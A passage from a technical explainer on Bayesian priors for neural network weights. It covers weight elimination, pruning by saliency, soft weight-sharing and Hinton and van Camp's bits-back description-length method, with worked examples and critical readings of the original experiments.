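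Williams (1994), in *Bayesian Regularisation and Pruning using a Laplace Prior*, likewise notes that the weight-elimination penalty resembles $\log(1+w^2)$, the penalty for a Cauchy prior. The Cauchy prior is proper, and its penalty keeps growing slowly for large weights instead of levelling off.

*Pattern Classification using Simplified Neural Networks* (2010) prunes with a later variant of weight elimination that is closer to the two-Gaussian mixture. It adds an ordinary weight decay term to the penalty, which turns the flat background into a broad Gaussian. This makes the prior proper and pulls large weights gently toward zero.

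### Changing λ during training

A $\lambda$ that is too small does nothing, and one that is too large drives every weight to zero. The right value also depends on how hard the problem is and can change as training proceeds. Weigend and colleagues therefore start at $\lambda=0$ and adjust it after each epoch, meaning each pass through the training data. They compare the training error with its value one epoch earlier, with its own running average, and with a target that the user sets:

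- If the error is below the target or has fallen since the last epoch, $\lambda$ goes up by a small step, of the order of one millionth.
- If the error is above the target and has not fallen, but is still below its running average, $\lambda$ goes down by the same step.
- If it is above the running average as well, $\lambda$ drops by 10%.

The prior density starts flat, and during training a bump rises from it and sharpens. Thirty years later, the prior annealing of Sun and colleagues changes the prior in much the same way.

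Adjusting $\lambda$ in response to the training error strains the Bayesian reading, because a prior is supposed to be fixed before the data come in. The paper says that a theory derived strictly from description length (the number of bits needed to send the weights and the network's errors) would contain no $\lambda$. It says $\lambda$ is needed because weight elimination captures only part of a network's complexity, and only approximately.

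### Forecasting sunspots and exchange rates

The first test was predicting the yearly average number of sunspots, a standard series for comparing forecasting methods. The network took the previous twelve years as inputs and started with eight hidden units between the inputs and the output, which weight elimination reduced to three. On iterated predictions, where the network's forecast for one year becomes an input for the next, its error on unseen years was half that of a benchmark statistical model by Howell Tong. Giving the network 48 past years instead of twelve did not make its predictions worse.

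The advantage is much smaller one year ahead. *On Design and Evaluation of Tapped-Delay Neural Network Architectures* (Svarer, Hansen and Larsen, 1993) lists one-step errors as a fraction of the variance of the series. For 1921 to 1955, the error is 0.086 for the weight elimination network and 0.097 for an earlier model by Tong and Lim. For 1956 to 1979, when the sun was unusually active, the weight elimination network has the larger error, 0.35 against 0.28.

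Exchange rates are a harder test, since daily changes are close to random. The task was to predict Tuesday's change in the German mark against the dollar from information available on Monday. The network had 61 inputs, five hidden units and 315 connections, and was trained on 501 Mondays between 1975 and 1984. The two test sets were 87 Mondays from before that period and 128 from after it.

With weight elimination, the predictions explained between 2.5 and 4.0 per cent of the variance, and their correlation with the actual changes was 0.21 ± 0.03 on both test sets. Networks with no protection against overfitting did very poorly on the test sets almost from the start of training. The same procedure gave no significant result on a randomised or time-reversed version of the series.

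The controls make it less likely that the procedure finds a signal in noise, but the test sets are small. If the series were unrelated, the correlation would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.11 for 87 points and 0.09 for 128 points, so a value of 0.21 is only about two standard deviations from zero in each.

It is also unclear whether eliminating weights was what helped. In the paper, adding fresh random noise to the inputs each time the network saw an example also prevented overfitting. A network without non-linear units did about as well when trained with weight elimination. Only one or two hidden units survived in the final network. The weights from the hidden units to the outputs were in the region where the penalty counts weights, but those from the inputs to the surviving units were small enough to be in the quadratic region, so weight elimination acted as weight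 decay on most of the remaining weights.

*An Overview of Neural Network Compression* (2020) conjectures that the weight-elimination penalty is more useful for networks with few parameters relative to their data, since very large networks have generalised better with weights close to zero. Nowlan and Hinton compared the penalty with a mixture that adapts during training and found that, even among small networks, its success depended on the task.

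### Other ways to remove weights

Rumelhart's suggestion circulated privately before Weigend and colleagues published it. Hanson and Pratt, in *Comparing Biases for Minimal Network Construction with Back-Propagation*, started from his formula with $w_0=1$ and applied the same idea to whole hidden units. Their penalty rises with the sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights and then flattens, following either a hyperbola or an exponential curve. Because it uses absolute values, it has a corner at zero, like the L1 penalty.

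On recordings of one speaker saying the ten digits, with only two examples of each digit for training, the exponential version cut the average number of hidden units from 17 to 12 and improved recognition of new recordings to 65 per cent. But on parity problems, where the network has to tell whether the number of ones in its input is odd, as many as 75 per cent of the runs failed to converge in the allotted time. One would expect such failures from non-convex penalties.

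In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla objected that penalties of this kind slow down learning and need fine-tuning to avoid catastrophic effects. They also argued for deleting the weights with the lowest saliency rather than the smallest weights. A weight's saliency is how much the training loss would rise without it. At a minimum the loss has no slope, so to a good approximation the rise is $\tfrac12 h w^2$, where $h$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the weight.

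The two weights with best values 2 and 0.1 have saliencies of 18 and 0.045. If the loss curvature were a thousand times greater for the second weight, its saliency would be 45 and it would be the one to keep. Reed and Marks note that a weight may be small only because its input has a large range.

Optimal brain damage trains the network without any special prior, deletes the weights with the lowest saliency, retrains and repeats. On a handwritten digit network with 2,578 free parameters, deleting about 1,500 of them left the error almost unchanged after retraining. Deleting the smallest weights instead raised the loss considerably faster. The method ignores interactions between weights. Hassibi and Stork (1992) account for these interactions in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* and report that optimal brain damage often removes the wrong weights.

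The contrast with penalties is less sharp than it looks, because the best solution under weight elimination also takes saliency into account. If a weight's best value is well above $w_0$, keeping the weight gives a lower total of error and penalty when its saliency exceeds roughly $\lambda$. Gradient descent may miss the best solution, because the penalty's pull at each step depends only on the weight's current size.

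The two methods can be compared directly on the sunspot series. Svarer and colleagues began with the same network of twelve inputs and eight hidden units and pruned it by optimal brain damage, with a little weight decay during training. Nine of their eleven networks ended with 12 to 16 parameters, compared with 43 for weight elimination. Their errors were similar to those of weight elimination, at 0.082 ± 0.007 for 1921 to 1955 and 0.35 ± 0.05 for 1956 to 1979. A fully connected network with twelve inputs and three hidden units has 43 parameters, so by that count weight elimination had removed five whole hidden units and no individual weights from the other three.

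## What changes when the mixture is learned along with the weights?

When the means, widths and proportions of the mixture adapt during training, the prior no longer has to favour zero. Its Gaussians can move to any values that many weights share and then pull those weights together. Nowlan and Hinton called this soft weight-sharing. It beat weight elimination on both tasks they tried, but only one task produced a learned mixture that looked like a narrow and a broad Gaussian centred at zero.

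### Tying weights by hand

Researchers already knew that some networks generalise better when certain weights are forced to be equal. In a convolutional network, every unit in a group applies the same set of weights to a different patch of the image. A group of 100 units looking at 5-by-5-pixel patches has 2,600 connections (counting one constant input per unit), but only 26 different weights to learn. This works because a pen stroke looks much the same wherever it appears. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* describes a network for reading zip codes that uses such constraints, and warns that designing them takes some effort. For most tasks, Hinton says in the 2013 lecture, nobody knows in advance which weights should be the same.

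A prior made of zero-centred Gaussians can't encourage such groups. Suppose that ten weights should all equal 2. Under the mixture from the worked example, with equal proportions and widths of 1 and 0.0025, the penalty $-\log p(w)$ for each of them is 3.6 nats. Replacing the broad Gaussian with one of width 0.1 centred at 2 lowers each penalty to $-0.7$ (it can be negative because a density can exceed one), a total reduction of 43 nats. The penalty for a weight of 1 rises from 2.1 to 49. The new prior strongly favours weights near 0 or near 2, but we had to choose the 2 by hand. Nowlan and Hinton instead learned the centre along with the weights.

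### The cost and its gradient

Nowlan and Hinton (1992), in *Simplifying Neural Networks by Soft Weight-Sharing*, call a set of weights simple if it has a high probability density under the mixture. For a network that predicts a number, the full cost is

$$C=\frac{1}{2\sigma_y^2}\sum_c (y_c-t_c)^2+n\log\sigma_y-\sum_i\log\sum_j\pi_j\,\mathcal N(w_i\mid\mu_j,\sigma_j^2)$$

Here $y_c$ is the network's output for training case $c$, $t_c$ is the correct answer and $n$ is the number of cases. The last term is the penalty from the mixture, whose Gaussians now have means $\mu_j$ as well as widths $\sigma_j$ and proportions $\pi_j$.

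The model assumes that the network's errors have standard deviation $\sigma_y$. This parameter takes the place of $\lambda$, since a smaller $\sigma_y$ gives the data more influence relative to the prior. Training also adjusts $\sigma_y$, and for any given weights the best $\sigma_y^2$ is the mean squared training error.

The slope of the cost with respect to one weight is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial w_i}=\frac{1}{\sigma_y^2}\sum_c (y_c-t_c)\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial w_i}+\sum_j r_j(w_i)\,\frac{w_i-\mu_j}{\sigma_j^2}$$

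where $r_j(w_i)$ is the responsibility of Gaussian $j$ for the weight. If every mean is zero, the second sum is the same pull towards zero as before. With free means, each Gaussian pulls the weight towards its own centre, in proportion to its responsibility and in inverse proportion to its variance.

The mixture's parameters respond to the weights in turn. With the weights held still, the cost is stationary when

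$$\mu_j=\frac{\sum_i r_j(w_i)\,w_i}{\sum_i r_j(w_i)},\qquad \sigma_j^2=\frac{\sum_i r_j(w_i)\,(w_i-\mu_j)^2}{\sum_i r_j(w_i)},\qquad \pi_j=\frac{1}{W}\sum_i r_j(w_i)$$

with $W$ the number of weights. Each Gaussian therefore tends towards the average and the spread of the weights it is responsible for, and its proportion tends towards its share of the total responsibility.

Nowlan and Hinton updated the weights and the mixture together, rather than alternating between them. They used conjugate gradient descent, which chooses each new direction from the current gradient and the previous direction. To keep each width $\sigma_j$ positive, they optimised $\log\sigma_j$. They wrote the proportions as a softmax, $\pi_j=e^{x_j}/\sum_k e^{x_k}$, and optimised the unconstrained numbers $x_j$, so the proportions stay positive and sum to one.

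Soft weight-sharing still treats all weights as if they needed the same precision, which Hinton later named as its main problem.

### How a Gaussian closes in on a group of weights

Nowlan and Hinton recommend starting with wide Gaussians. Several Gaussians then share responsibility for most weights, and the grouping stays loose while the network begins to learn the task. As the Gaussians narrow, the groups become distinct.

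A small example shows why the widths shrink. Suppose three weights have best values $c$ of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, each weight has a training loss of $\tfrac92(w-c)^2$, and one Gaussian centred at 1 has all the responsibility for them. If its width is 0.5, it pulls the weight at 1.1 towards 1 with a force of 0.4. But the width that best fits the three weights is 0.08, and at that width the pull is 15. The weights then move closer together, which makes the best width smaller still, and this repeats until all three weights equal 1. The training loss rises by only 0.09.

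The training loss can stop this process if the weights need to differ. When the loss has curvature $a$ in every weight of the group, the weights stay apart only if the values that minimize the loss have a standard deviation of at least $2/\sqrt a$. For $a=9$ that is 0.67, far more than the 0.08 in the example. The three weights would stay apart if the curvature were above 600.

The loss has no lowest value, because a Gaussian centred exactly on some weights can keep narrowing. Each halving of its width lowers the loss by another 0.69 nats for each of those weights. This can happen even around a single weight, while the other Gaussians cover the rest. A useful solution is therefore at best a local minimum.

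Collapse does no harm when the weights in a group ought to be equal, since it amounts to tying them by hand, but it can happen too early. *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression* (2017), which revived the method to make trained networks smaller, warns that a mixture that collapses too fast may leave weights behind, because a narrow Gaussian has almost no influence on distant weights. At a weight of 1.5, the density of a Gaussian centred at 1 is 61 per cent of its peak if the width is 0.5, but less than a hundred-millionth if the width is 0.08. In the second case, another Gaussian will take responsibility for the weight.

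Nowlan and Hinton's log widths help here as well. The slope of the cost with respect to $\sigma_j$ grows without bound as a Gaussian collapses, while the slope with respect to $\log\sigma_j$ never exceeds the number of weights in the group. The width then shrinks more steadily, though nothing stops it from shrinking. The 2017 paper suggests choosing the learning rate carefully or putting a prior on the variances. It uses the inverse-gamma distribution, whose density is practically zero for variances near zero.

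Hinton's lecture calls the fitting of the mixture to the weights "empirical Bayes", meaning that the data determine the prior that is supposed to regularise the fit to them. Strict empirical Bayes chooses the prior that makes the data most probable on average over all weights drawn from that prior. With a fixed $\sigma_y$, this average can't exceed the probability of the data under the best single set of weights, so a collapsing Gaussian can't gain an unlimited reward. Nowlan and Hinton fitted the prior to one set of weights, which takes much less computation but makes that unlimited reward possible. Later, *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* kept its two-Gaussian prior fixed, partly to avoid fitting a prior to the training data.

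### Detecting a shift

The first task was to tell which way a pattern had shifted. The network received ten random bits followed by the same ten bits shifted one place left or right, with the bit that fell off one end reappearing at the other. The correct output was +1 for a left shift and -1 for a right shift. A good solution can use the same small detector many times, because comparing bit 3 of the first pattern with bit 4 of the second is the same job as comparing bit 4 with bit 5. Nowlan and Hinton chose the task because good solutions repeat weights in this way, so it favours their method.

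The network had 20 inputs, ten hidden units, one output and 101 weights. Nowlan and Hinton generated 2,400 patterns and used 100 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,300 for testing. They deliberately kept the training set very small because a penalty should matter most when there is little training data. Only 2,048 different patterns exist, so some must have been repeated, and probably about 5 per cent of the test cases also appeared in the training set, which would help every method.

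They trained ten networks with each method, starting from the same ten sets of initial weights. Early stopping ends training at the point where performance on the validation set is best. Networks trained this way got 98.8 per cent of the training cases right on average, and all the others got every training case right. The methods differed much more on the test cases.

| Method | Test cases correct (%) |
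|---|---|
| No penalty | 67.3 ± 5.7 |
| Early stopping | 83.5 ± 5.1 |
| Weight elimination | 89.8 ± 3.0 |
| Soft weight-sharing, 5 Gaussians | 95.6 ± 2.7 |
| Soft weight-sharing, 10 Gaussians | 97.1 ± 2.1 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the ten runs, the gap between weight elimination and five Gaussians is about 4.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between five and ten Gaussians is only about 1.4 standard errors. Weight elimination may have been at a slight disadvantage because it ran with a fixed $\lambda$, chosen by cross-validation, instead of the schedule its inventors used.

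The prior with more parameters gave the better result. Its ten Gaussians have 29 free parameters, which the training objective doesn't penalise, for a network of 101 weights. In a typical run, training removed two of the ten by driving their proportions to zero. Three became very broad and formed a flat background. The remaining five were distinct peaks, and none of the components with appreciable mass had its mean at zero.

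Nowlan and Hinton conclude that this network did not contain many inessential weights, and that weight elimination may have done worse because it assumes there are many. They limit the conclusion to this problem and this architecture. A fully connected network with these units would have at least 210 weights, so more than half of the possible connections were missing from the start. Each missing connection is in effect a weight fixed at zero, so a fully connected network might well have learned a peak at zero.

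### Predicting sunspots

For the second task, Nowlan and Hinton reused the sunspot series and network from the weight-elimination study. They trained on the years up to 1920 and tested one-year-ahead predictions on 1921 to 1955. They compared their results with those of weight elimination, the statistical model by Tong and Lim, and He and Lapedes's radial basis functions (units that respond most strongly to inputs near a particular point). The errors are again fractions of the variance of the series.

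| Model | Test error |
|---|---|
| Tong and Lim | 0.097 |
| He and Lapedes | 0.092 |
| Weight elimination | 0.086 |
| Soft weight-sharing, 3 Gaussians | 0.077 ± 0.0029 |
| Soft weight-sharing, 8 Gaussians | 0.072 ± 0.0022 |

With eight Gaussians, the error is 16 per cent lower than with weight elimination, and also lower than the average error that Svarer and colleagues later got by pruning the same kind of network. According to Hinton, soft weight-sharing also gave the lowest errors on iterated predictions many years ahead. In the lecture, he interprets the hidden units as four rules. The simplest, computed by two of the units, predicts a high number if last year's was high.

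This time, the eight learned Gaussians ended up close to a mixture of two zero-centred ones, one broad and one narrow. That is almost the prior that Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman had built into weight elimination, and Nowlan and Hinton suggest that this is why weight elimination works well on sunspots. So the narrow-and-broad form describes the weights well for some tasks and poorly for others. The two results don't show which kind of task is more common, and both networks were tiny by later standards.

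It is also unclear what produced the improvement on the sunspot data. If both Gaussians in the best mixture are centered at zero, learning the means can't have contributed much, and the gain may have come from learning the widths and proportions. A mixture with learned widths but means fixed at zero would have tested this, but Nowlan and Hinton's conference paper doesn't include that experiment.

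The margin over the rival models is also less secure than the small ± figures suggest. Those figures are standard deviations over ten sets of initial weights, but each rival's result comes from a single run, and Nowlan and Hinton say this makes the significance of the differences hard to judge. Initial weights can matter a good deal. Naftaly, Intrator and Horn (1997), in *Optimal ensemble averaging of neural networks*, significantly reduced the variance of predictions by averaging networks that differed only in their initial weights. All the models were also tested on the same 35 years. An average of 35 squared errors has a standard error of about a quarter of its value if the errors are independent and Gaussian. Some of this uncertainty cancels when two models predict the same years, but probably not all of it. The comparison also leaves out 1956 to 1979, when weight elimination did worse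 than Tong and Lim's model.

An informal modern re-run, cybertronai's *Sunspots time-series prediction with soft weight-sharing*, found a much smaller benefit. It trained networks from five random starts and measured the mean squared error on the same test years. The average was 0.00420 with a learned mixture, 0.00422 with weight decay and 0.00432 with no penalty. The standard deviation between starts was 0.0001 for the first two and 0.0002 for the third, so no method was clearly better.

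Among other changes, the re-run used sixteen hidden units instead of eight, a different optimiser and one Gaussian fixed at zero. It also multiplied the prior's penalty by a constant 0.0005. Multiplying the cost $C$ by $\sigma_y^2$ shows that this constant should be about equal to the mean squared training error, which was 0.005. The prior was therefore about ten times weaker than in the original formula, and the near-tie with weight decay is only weak evidence against Nowlan and Hinton's result.

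Even this weak prior changed the weights. In the run for which cybertronai gives details, about 100 of the 208 weights ended up near zero, about 50 near 0.27 and about 15 near -0.7. The fixed Gaussian guaranteed some attraction to zero, but the other two clusters came from training. Nowlan and Hinton's sunspot mixture lacked these nonzero clusters, though the data were nearly the same.

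## Why give each weight a distribution instead of a single value?

Some weights must be precise and others can be rough, but a prior over single values does not distinguish them. Soft weight-sharing penalizes each weight according to its density under the mixture, which depends only on the weight's value. Hinton and van Camp objected in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993) that this ignores precision. A network takes much less information to describe if some of its weights can be very imprecise without much effect on its predictions. Hinton and van Camp therefore gave each weight a Gaussian distribution, trained its mean and width, and penalized wide distributions less.

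### Description length

Hinton and van Camp start from Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, under which the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest total description of the model and its errors. They imagine a sender and a receiver who have agreed on the layout of a network. Both have the inputs of every training case, but only the sender has the correct outputs. The sender trains the network, then sends the weights and the network's error on each case. The receiver runs the network and adds the errors to its outputs to recover the correct outputs exactly.

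Nobody has to send the message, because only its length matters. A network that memorises its training cases has tiny errors, but its weights take many bits to send. Hinton and van Camp expect good generalisation when the weights contain much less information than the correct outputs do.

If two people agree on a probability distribution, they can send a value of probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. An exact real number would take infinitely many bits, so the sender rounds each weight to a multiple of some small step $t$. The rounded value has a probability of about $t\,p(w)$ under the prior, and sending it costs

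$$-\log t-\log p(w)$$

The second term is the penalty from MAP training, such as weight decay or the soft weight-sharing penalty. The first term drops out only because every weight has the same $t$.

The rounding step $t$ can account for most of a weight's code length. Under a unit Gaussian prior, a weight of 0.5 takes 7.95 nats to encode when $t=0.001$ and 3.35 nats when $t=0.1$. If the network would perform just as well with the coarser value, the other 4.6 nats are what Hinton and van Camp call "a terrible waste of bits". Choosing a separate $t$ for each weight would mean sending all those steps too. Rounding during training also makes it difficult to search for good weights, because the code length of a rounded weight has no smooth derivative. Adding Gaussian noise to the weights avoids both problems.

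### Getting the random bits back

The "bits back" argument shows that a noisy weight takes fewer bits to send than an exact one, even though it has both a mean and a width. Let $q$ be the weight's distribution after training and $p$ the prior.

1. The sender draws a precise value $w$ from $q$, rounded to a very fine step $t$, and uses a string of random bits to make the draw. Picking a value of probability $t\,q(w)$ uses up $-\log t-\log q(w)$ nats of randomness.
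2. The sender codes $w$ under the prior, at a cost of $-\log t-\log p(w)$, and then sends the errors that the network makes with the drawn weights.
3. The receiver reconstructs the correct outputs and so has the whole training set. Running the sender's training algorithm on it gives the receiver the same $q$.
4. From $q$ and $w$, the receiver works out which random bits the sender used. Those bits have arrived along with everything else, so their number comes off the bill.

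The difference between the two amounts is $\log q(w)-\log p(w)$. The step $t$ has cancelled, so it can be as fine as one likes. Averaged over the values that the sender might draw, the cost is

$$\int q(w)\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\,dw=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the scheme to a 1990 paper by Wallace and credit Hinton and van Camp with the name. They point out that the sender could replace the random bits with a second message, which makes it easier to accept subtracting those bits from the message length. If $q$ puts all its probability on one value, the sender has no choice to make, so no bits are subtracted and the weight takes as many bits to send as an ordinary rounded weight.

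For a Gaussian $q$ with mean $\mu$ and width $\sigma$, and a Gaussian prior with mean $\mu_p$ and width $\sigma_p$, the cost is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\log\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2-\sigma_p^2+(\mu-\mu_p)^2}{2\sigma_p^2}$$

The table applies this to a weight with mean 0.5 under a unit Gaussian prior, with $t=0.001$.

| Width of the weight's distribution | Sent (nats) | Refunded (nats) | Net cost (nats) |
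|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.96 | 6.02 | 1.93 |
| 0.5 | 8.08 | 7.63 | 0.44 |

A weight drawn from the wider distribution takes slightly more bits to send, because it falls further from zero on average, but the receiver recovers many more of the random bits used to choose it. A weight with mean 0 and width 1 adds no net bits, because its distribution is the same as the prior.

### What noise costs in accuracy

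Noise in the weights also makes the predictions worse. Hinton shows this for a single linear unit with output $wx$ and correct answer $y$. If $w$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is $(y-\mu x)^2+x^2\sigma^2$. The noise adds $x^2\sigma^2$ to the error, so a weight on a large input has to be more precise.

The one-weight example from earlier sections shows the trade-off. Its training loss is $\tfrac a2(w-2)^2$, and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the weight adds $\tfrac a2\sigma^2$ on average. Adding the KL cost under a unit Gaussian prior and minimising the total gives a variance of $1/(a+1)$ and a mean of $2a/(a+1)$, which is also the weight that weight decay with $\lambda=1$ gives.

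| Curvature of the loss, $a$ | Best mean | Best width | Cost of the weight (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 0.32 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.03 | 5.0 |

Optimal Brain Damage uses the curvature of the error to decide which weights to delete. When each weight has a distribution, the same curvature determines how precisely the weight is specified. If a weight hardly affects the fit, its distribution widens until the weight adds almost nothing to the description length.

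In a network with hidden units, the expected error is harder to calculate. Hinton and van Camp treat the noise in each weight as independent of the noise in the others, an assumption now known as mean-field. The total input to a hidden unit is then Gaussian, with a mean and variance that are easy to compute. The unit's output is not Gaussian, but if the output units are linear, the expected squared error depends only on the mean and variance of each hidden unit's output. Hinton and van Camp computed these in advance for a 300-by-300 grid of input means and variances, and interpolated between the grid points. The method works only for networks with one hidden layer.

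### A bound for the mixture

Hinton and van Camp kept the learned mixture of soft weight-sharing as their prior, with Gaussians $P_i$ in proportions $\pi_i$. But the KL divergence from a Gaussian to a mixture has no closed form, because it contains the logarithm of a sum. They replaced it with an upper bound that uses only the KL divergences $G_i$ from $q$ to each $P_i$.

To derive the bound, take any probabilities $r_i$ that sum to one. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

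$$\log\sum_i\pi_iP_i(w)=\log\sum_i r_i\,\frac{\pi_iP_i(w)}{r_i}\;\ge\;\sum_i r_i\log\frac{\pi_iP_i(w)}{r_i}$$

Putting this into the KL divergence and averaging over $q$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\;\le\;\sum_i r_i\left(G_i+\log\frac{r_i}{\pi_i}\right)$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $r_i$ is proportional to $\pi_ie^{-G_i}$. Every bracket then has the same value, and the bound becomes

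$$-\log\sum_i\pi_i\,e^{-G_i}$$

It is also the length of an actual code. The sender picks Gaussian $i$ with probability $r_i$, announces the choice with a message of length $-\log\pi_i$, and sends the weight using that Gaussian at a net length of $G_i$. The receiver later recovers the random bits used to make the choice, which reduces the net length by $-\log r_i$.

The $r_i$ resemble responsibilities, but one set of $r_i$ applies to the weight's whole distribution rather than to a single value. The bound is therefore loose when different parts of the distribution belong to different Gaussians. The table shows this for the worked example's narrow-and-broad mixture, which has equal proportions and widths of 0.0025 and 1.

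| Mean | Width | KL to the narrow Gaussian | KL to the broad Gaussian | Bound | Exact KL to the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 0 | 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 4.69 | 2.17 |
| 0 | 1 | 81,371 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 21,154 | 1.9 | 2.63 | 2.63 |

A noisy weight can have a low penalty under this prior if it is almost exactly zero, with a width that matches the narrow Gaussian, or if it is so uncertain that it matches the broad one. A weight centred on zero with a width of 0.01 matches neither, and the bound on its penalty is more than twice the true value.

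Noisy weights also remove a danger of soft weight-sharing, where a Gaussian centred exactly on some weights could lower the cost without limit by narrowing. With noisy weights, the cost is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so narrowing can't lower it below zero. Hinton and van Camp still let the data determine the mixture, and remark, "This is a funny kind of prior!" They ignore the cost of sending the mixture's own parameters.

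### The variational free energy

Adding the cost of the errors to the cost of the weights gives the total description length, up to a constant:

$$F=-\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

This is the two-part cost for training a Bayesian neural network, which now has a meaning in bits. Bayes' rule allows us to replace $p(D\mid w)\,p(w)$ with $p(w\mid D)\,p(D)$, and then

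$$F=\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big)-\log p(D)$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, so the $q$ closest to the true posterior, as measured by this divergence, gives the shortest description. Since the divergence is never negative, $F$ can't fall below $-\log p(D)$. A short description therefore guarantees that $p(D)$, the probability of the data averaged over the prior, is large. This probability is known as the evidence, and Honkela and Valpola use this bound on it to compare models.

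In the one-weight example with $a=9$, the expected loss is 0.63 nats and the KL divergence between the weight's distribution and its prior is 2.32 nats, so $F$ is 2.95 nats. This equals minus the log evidence, the lowest value $F$ can take, because the true posterior is Gaussian. In a real network the true posterior is not Gaussian, and $F$ exceeds this limit by the KL divergence between the approximate and true posteriors.

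The name comes from physics, where the Helmholtz free energy of a system at temperature 1 is its expected energy minus its entropy. Here the energy of a weight setting is $-\log p(D,w)$, and the entropy is the number of random bits recovered. *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy* (Hinton and Zemel, 1993) applied the same reasoning to autoencoders, networks that turn an input into a code and then reconstruct the input from it. The description is shortest when the network picks its codes at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially with the description length each code gives. The $r_i$ of the mixture bound have the same form.

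### The peptide experiment

Hinton and van Camp tested the method on a task with very little data, where limiting the information in the weights should help most. The network predicted the effectiveness of peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, from 128 numbers describing each molecule. They trained it on 105 molecules and tested it on the other 420. With four hidden units, it had 521 weights, about five per training molecule.

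The prior was a mixture of five Gaussians whose means started evenly spaced from -0.24 to 0.24. Training adjusted the mixture together with the mean and width of each weight's distribution. The errors below are fractions of the squared error from always guessing the test set's average answer.

| Method | Relative test error |
|---|---|
| Network, no penalty | 0.967 |
| Network, weight decay tuned on part of the training set | 0.317 |
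| Network, weight decay tuned on the test set | 0.291 |
| Linear regression, no penalty | 35.6 |
| Linear regression, L2 penalty tuned on the test set | 0.291 |
| Network with noisy weights and a learned mixture | 0.286 |

The last figure comes from the run with the lowest total cost among five random starts. It beats weight decay tuned without the test set by about 10 per cent, and the method needed no separate tuning of the penalty. But the results tuned on the test set are nearly as good, and one of them comes from a linear model. Hinton and van Camp think the small weights kept the hidden units of the weight decay network in their linear range, making it in effect a linear model too. They call the results preliminary, and a gap this small on one task is weak evidence of how the method compares with others in general.

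The weights formed three fairly sharp clusters, which Hinton described as a few large positive weights, a few large negative ones and many zeros. A narrow-and-broad mixture would have captured the peak at zero, but has no separate peaks for the other two clusters.

When Hinton and van Camp applied the full weight cost from the start, training quickly made all the weights equal and negative, and the network predicted the average answer using only the bias of its output unit (a constant added to that unit's input). To avoid this, they multiplied the weight cost by 0.05 at first and raised the multiplier to 1 in eleven steps, with 100 updates at each value before the last.

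The trick did not change which solution had the lowest total description length. Hinton and van Camp admit that it was the useless one, whose relative error was about 1. They call this "a serious embarrassment" for the minimum description length principle or for their way of describing the weights. Under their own criterion for choosing among the five runs, they would have picked this solution if one of the runs had ended there.

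A rough calculation shows how easily this happens. The description length of the errors is half the number of training cases times the logarithm of the mean squared error. Cutting the training error to a fifth therefore shortens the description by $\tfrac{105}{2}\log 5\approx 84$ nats, or 0.16 nats for each of the 521 weights. If nine weights in ten belonged to one sharp peak of the prior and the rest to another, just specifying the right peak would take 0.33 nats per weight on average, more than this saving. In the useless solution all the weights but one are equal, so the learned prior can narrow around their shared value, and encoding them takes almost no nats.

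The method may also overestimate the description length of the useful solution. Hinton and van Camp note that it overestimates the information in the weights if their noise ought to be correlated. The mixture bound can add to the overestimate. So the problem may come from the approximations rather than from description length itself. The same tendency towards empty solutions switches off whole units in modern variational networks.

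### Two other ways to approximate the posterior

After ordinary training, MacKay approximated the posterior by a Gaussian around the trained weights. The second derivatives of the loss and penalty at those weights set the Gaussian's widths and correlations. He used this approximation to estimate the evidence by multiplying the likelihood of the trained network by an "Occam factor", which is roughly the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. If a weight could have been anywhere in a range of 10 and the data narrow that range to 0.1, it contributes a factor of 0.01, which lowers the log evidence by 4.6 nats.

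MacKay used the evidence to set the strength of weight decay without validation data. In his interpolation problem, the evidence also followed the test error closely across networks, but much less closely when he forced all the weights to decay at the same rate. This match therefore depended on the prior suiting the network.

Neal, in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics*, avoided any assumption about the posterior's shape by drawing samples from it. The sampler treats the weights as the position of a moving particle whose potential energy is minus the log posterior. It gives the particle a random push, follows its motion for 1,000 small steps, and then accepts or rejects the new position based on the change in total energy. The rejections correct the error from using finite steps.

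Neal's test was to predict the position of a two-jointed robot arm from two inputs, using a network with 16 hidden units and 200 noisy training cases. One run produced a sequence of 500 networks, which took 500,000 gradient calculations and about four hours. He discarded the first half and averaged the outputs of the remaining 250. The test error was 0.00559, slightly better than any result from conventional training. Noise in the answers accounts for about 0.005 of that error, so little room for improvement remained.

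Hinton and van Camp's method needs less computation than Neal's sampling, and it takes the width of the posterior into account during training, whereas MacKay's does so only afterwards. Its weakness is that it assumes the noise in different weights is independent. MacKay had found strong correlations between the weights of conventionally trained networks. Hinton and van Camp replied that their training would push the noise towards independence, because their method overestimates the number of bits needed to describe the weights when the noise is correlated.

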